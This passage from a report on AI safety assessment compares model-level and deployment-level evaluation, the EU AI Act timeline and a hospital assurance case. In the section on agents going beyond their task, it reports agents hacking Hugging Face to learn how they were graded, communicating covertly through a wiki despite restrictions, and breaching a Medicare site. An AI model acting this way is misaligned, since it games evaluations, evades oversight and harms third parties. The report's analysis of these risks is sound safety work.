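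But Fabric covers only the early steps of an assessment. Jorgensen and colleagues could not verify what interviewees told them, and they draw no conclusions about whether the safeguards work. They found many participants through their own contacts, so the 20 organisations may be more open or more careful than most. Most interviewees couldn't name any best-practice guidelines for governing AI, and some wanted to know how other organisations do it.

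Fabric leaves organisations unnamed unless they ask for credit, which may be one reason 20 of them agreed to take part. Singapore's testers could do the same with their results. A hospital that won't publish its error rate under its own name might agree to appear as one of ten unnamed hospitals, and other hospitals could then compare their own tools' error rates with the range.

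## Whether to assess the model or its use

Researchers also disagree about what to assess. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), three safety engineers at the University of York call model-level assessment "upstream" work and assessment in the place of use "downstream" work. They use the example of a humanoid robot to show why the place matters. In a care home, the robot needs a limit on how hard it can push against a frail resident, while in a factory, maintenance staff need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they go near it.

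Most people would keep assessing both models and their uses, but they disagree about which kind of assessment is better at preventing the worst harm, and therefore about who should do most of the work.

### The case for starting with the model

A model that can plan a cyberattack has that ability in every sector that uses it, and the attacker may not work in any of them. A hospital that assesses its own chatbot will miss this attacker. An AI with harmful goals of its own would likewise have those goals in every sector. If the developer removes the ability or corrects the goals before release, thousands of deployers don't each have to do so.

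This matters most when a single failure could be catastrophic. Suppose 1,000 organisations use an agent that would try to copy itself onto outside computers, and each has a 99.9% chance of stopping it. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 1,000 stop it is about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The least careful organisation could therefore decide the outcome for everyone, whereas a careless clinic harms its own patients. This is a good reason for developers' safety frameworks to focus on a few extreme dangers, and for the experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey to hold developers highly responsible.

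A developer who assesses a model without knowing its use can learn only so much. Car makers sometimes analyse a part separately from any particular car. McDermid and colleagues give the example of an electric motor that might drive a single wheel in one design and a whole axle in another. In their experience, covering every possible arrangement is harder than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor. This limitation matters more for everyday errors than for dangerous abilities, because testers don't need to know who will buy a model to find out whether it can break into a server.

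### The case for starting with the use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue for the other side in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world only as fast as people and organisations learned to use them. They don't use "normal" to mean harmless or unimportant.

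Their first argument against relying on the model is that it lacks context. A criminal might use AI to collect public information about a company's staff, pick a target and write a persuasive email that tricks the target into giving away a password. A model that receives only the request for a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud, so it has to turn away honest users or risk helping a criminal. Access to the user's private data would make it easier to identify the user's intentions, but would create a new security risk. Email filters and browser warnings can stop the attack regardless of who or what wrote the email.

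Narayanan and Kapoor reason similarly about an AI with bad goals. In their account, a very capable AI can escape human control only if it also gains power, the ability to change its environment. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep power from such an AI, so they focus on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power, for example with narrow access rights, automatic cut-offs and audits. They also expect organisations to try an AI on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, the owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to find out whether it is.

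*AI as Normal Technology* does not oppose training models to behave well, and it holds both deployers and developers primarily responsible for preventing accidents. It also warns that a sector is not always the right unit to assess, because risk may vary more between tasks within a sector than between sectors. An insurer's AI, for example, might decide claims or only read scanned forms. The contrast between railway timetables and driverless trains supports this, so analysts should assess a particular task in a particular place.

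### Replies from both sides

The email example is less convincing for abilities with few innocent uses. Hardly anyone needs detailed help to make a virus more contagious, so refusing does little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor made the argument about context in an earlier post, *AI safety is not a model property*. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts part of that argument. It argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either don't help anyone choose where to put a safeguard.

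Slow adoption also doesn't protect against misuse, because criminals can use a model before institutions such as hospitals adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), a response to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their account, Thompson thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary measures, such as keeping some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such limits gain at most a few months, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They would rather pay for resilience, for instance by using AI to find weaknesses in hospitals and power grids, and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

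A few months could be valuable to a bank with a backlog of unfixed flaws, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions may help in the short run. A bigger problem is that their plan requires the most from the organisations least able to carry it out. A small water company, for example, does not get better at repairing its software when a new model makes attacks easier. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many hospitals and grids are poorly defended and that the US government has done little about it.

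*AI is not normal technology* criticises the historical comparison itself, pointing out that gradual early effects don't prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. This is correct, but history can't show that AI will break the pattern either. Recent incidents with AI agents are more useful evidence.

### Agents that go beyond their task

In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, discuss this and similar cases, including one in which agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) examines three incidents with OpenAI and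 Anthropic models and stresses that nobody had specifically authorised what the agents did.

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, AI safety researchers largely see these incidents as a crisis of alignment. They expect agents to learn to reason covertly, which would make such incidents more common and more damaging. Cybersecurity specialists mostly see the incidents as the result of companies neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan are closer to the specialists' view. They argue that known controls would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that companies would probably achieve more by spending extra money on control than on alignment. But they don't think anyone has worked out how to control ever more capable agents, and they want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

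They also admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. The first admission matters most to this dispute, because their 2025 argument relied on organisations trying an AI on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. These agents did damage before anyone had released them. So did the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics website.

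They still maintain that the warnings come early, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This is true of the known incidents, but an agent that hid its traces well would not be among them. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record even the Medicare breach.

In the incidents, the model is also hard to separate from its use. During training and testing, the developer is the user, so it makes sense to analyse its staff, computers and access rights as one would analyse a hospital's. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies STPA to loss of control for a related reason, treating the AI as part of a system of people and technology.

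Future incidents could settle more of the argument. If companies with strict controls stop having them, Kapoor and Narayanan will have been largely right. If agents keep escaping well-designed controls, hospitals and banks can't rely on them either, and the model's goals will matter much more.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act regulates both general-purpose models, according to their capabilities, and AI systems, according to the risks they pose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains this in a timeline, which the Parliament updated in October 2026.

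Developers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, wherever people later use it.

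Separate rules cover high-risk uses. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who can get a loan and controlling safety in transport. The supplier of such a system has to manage its risks and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer has to follow the instructions, watch for problems and appoint competent people to oversee the system. A deployer that adapts someone else's system to a high-risk use also takes on the supplier's duties, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

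The Act lists uses rather than whole sectors and exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, so it partly avoids the problem Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. Much hospital AI is not on the list, but a tool may still count as high-risk if medical device rules apply to it.

A model's developer must explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build products on it. The supplier of a high-risk product must then give the deployer instructions that cover the product's purpose, accuracy, known risks and the human checks it needs. A hospital that only buys subscriptions to a general chatbot can receive neither the explanation nor the instructions, because it builds nothing and its use may not be high-risk.

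Only the first step is in force, because in 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems with an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Part of the Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Most transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI | In force since August 2026 |
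| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems released before August 2026 | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as credit scoring | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as surgical robots | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

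One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Companies that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. The Commission hasn't yet asked for standards on general-purpose models. Developers of these models can follow a code of practice instead, but it doesn't give them the same presumption.

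Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and describes the changes as "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, deployers have more time to prepare but will eventually face much the same duties. Until then, the EU enforces its rules for models but leaves most high-risk uses to older laws, such as those on medical devices and banking. This split arose because lawmakers ran out of time to write the standards for high-risk uses, not because they decided model-level assessment was more important.

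### Joining the two in an assurance case

Developers and safety engineers both write assurance cases, often called safety cases, to argue from evidence that a system is safe enough. But they usually make different claims. Google DeepMind's 2024 safety framework already called for a safety case before it released some models with dangerous abilities. McDermid and colleagues discuss four arguments that a developer might use:

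- inability, meaning that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting;
- control, meaning that existing safeguards would prevent one;
- trustworthiness, meaning that the model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended;
- deference, meaning that an AI adviser at least as credible as human experts judges the model safe.

They doubt that anyone can make a strong inability argument without understanding how the model works internally. They are even more sceptical of deferring to an adviser, which could share the model's faults.

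Most work on developers' safety cases, such as the research that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* listed in 2026, is about preventing catastrophes or aligning advanced AI. An argument that a model can't build a weapon is little help to a hospital pharmacist worried about wrong doses.

McDermid and colleagues therefore propose a modular case. The first module covers the general-purpose model, the second covers the model after it has been adapted for a purpose, and the third covers the whole system, including the people who oversee it. The fourth covers ethics, such as whether the benefits justify the remaining risk and whether the people affected accept it. The proposal is a sketch, and they regard the links between upstream and downstream analysis as a subject for research.

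The links matter because a developer's test result can mean different things in different settings. McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeeded in tens of percent of cases in some tests, while safety engineers often aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million hours. This gap is alarming for a chatbot that anyone can use but matters less for a tool that only a ward's doctors can type into, although a patient's record could still contain text written to get round the safeguards.

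### A small case for a hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant to draft discharge letters, which tell family doctors what medicines a patient should take at home. A hospital doctor checks and signs each letter. The figures in this example are invented.

The hospital claims that no more than 3 letters in 1,000 will go out with a dangerous medicine error, the rate it found in letters that doctors wrote without AI. It argues that the assistant rarely makes such errors and that doctors catch most of those it does make.

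Before testing, the hospital lists the possible errors. McDermid and colleagues suggest adapting HAZOP, an older method in which analysts use prompt words to imagine how a process could go wrong. "Omission" might mean a missing medicine, "commission" a medicine the ward had stopped, "too much" a wrong dose, and "other than" a medicine from another patient's record. The developer's tests can improve this list. If the developer has found that its model loses items from long documents, the hospital knows to include patients with long medicine lists in its tests.

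| Module | Claim | Evidence | Source | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Hostile text in a record rarely changes the model's behaviour | Security tests and known weaknesses | Developer | Needs new tests |
| Model adapted for letters | About 1% of drafts contain a dangerous error | 20 bad drafts in 2,000 past cases | Hospital | Unknown until the hospital repeats the test |
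| Whole system | Doctors miss about 10% of these errors | 10 of 100 planted errors missed | Hospital | Uncertain, because the errors may be of a new kind |
| Ethics | The benefits justify the remaining risk | Time saved, comparison with ordinary letters, patients' views | Hospital | Depends on the other three |

The best estimate is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 dangerous letter in 1,000. Both tests were fairly small, so the true rates could plausibly be as high as 1.5% and 18%. That would give 2.7 in 1,000, which is still within the limit. The test with planted errors is the weaker evidence, because doctors who know about the test may read more carefully than usual.

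Then the developer updates the model, and dangerous errors fall from 1% of drafts to 0.8%. The old model mostly made mistakes with doses, which doctors noticed, but the new one mostly leaves medicines out. Doctors now miss 40% of the errors, so the rate of missed errors rises to 0.008 × 0.4, or 3.2 in 1,000 drafts. The claim is no longer true, even though the developer's own tests would show that the model had improved.

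If the hospital sends 200 letters a day and takes three weeks to repeat its tests, 4,200 letters go out in the meantime. About 13 of them contain a dangerous error, compared with 4 under the old model. McDermid and colleagues point out that safety engineers have traditionally examined updates less closely than the first release, a practice that suits syringe pumps better than language models.

The hospital could close much of this gap with a contract that requires advance notice of a new version and lets it keep the old one until it has tested the new one. The AI Act doesn't guarantee a hospital either right, though it requires the model's developer to maintain up-to-date information for companies that build on the model. If an urgent security fix can't wait for the tests, a pharmacist could check every letter for three weeks, or the doctors could go back to writing the letters themselves.

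The hospital also has no good way to check the developer's module, and sector regulators may not be able to help. McDermid and colleagues say that shipping authorities, for example, lack both the legal powers and the capacity for upstream assurance. A specialist body could examine the module once per version and share its findings with every sector, while hospitals and their regulators focused on the rest.

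McDermid and colleagues also see value in having an opposing team write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case. A hospital could do this on a small scale by giving a pharmacist a few days to find patients for whom the assistant drafts dangerous letters, then checking whether the ward's doctors would have signed them.
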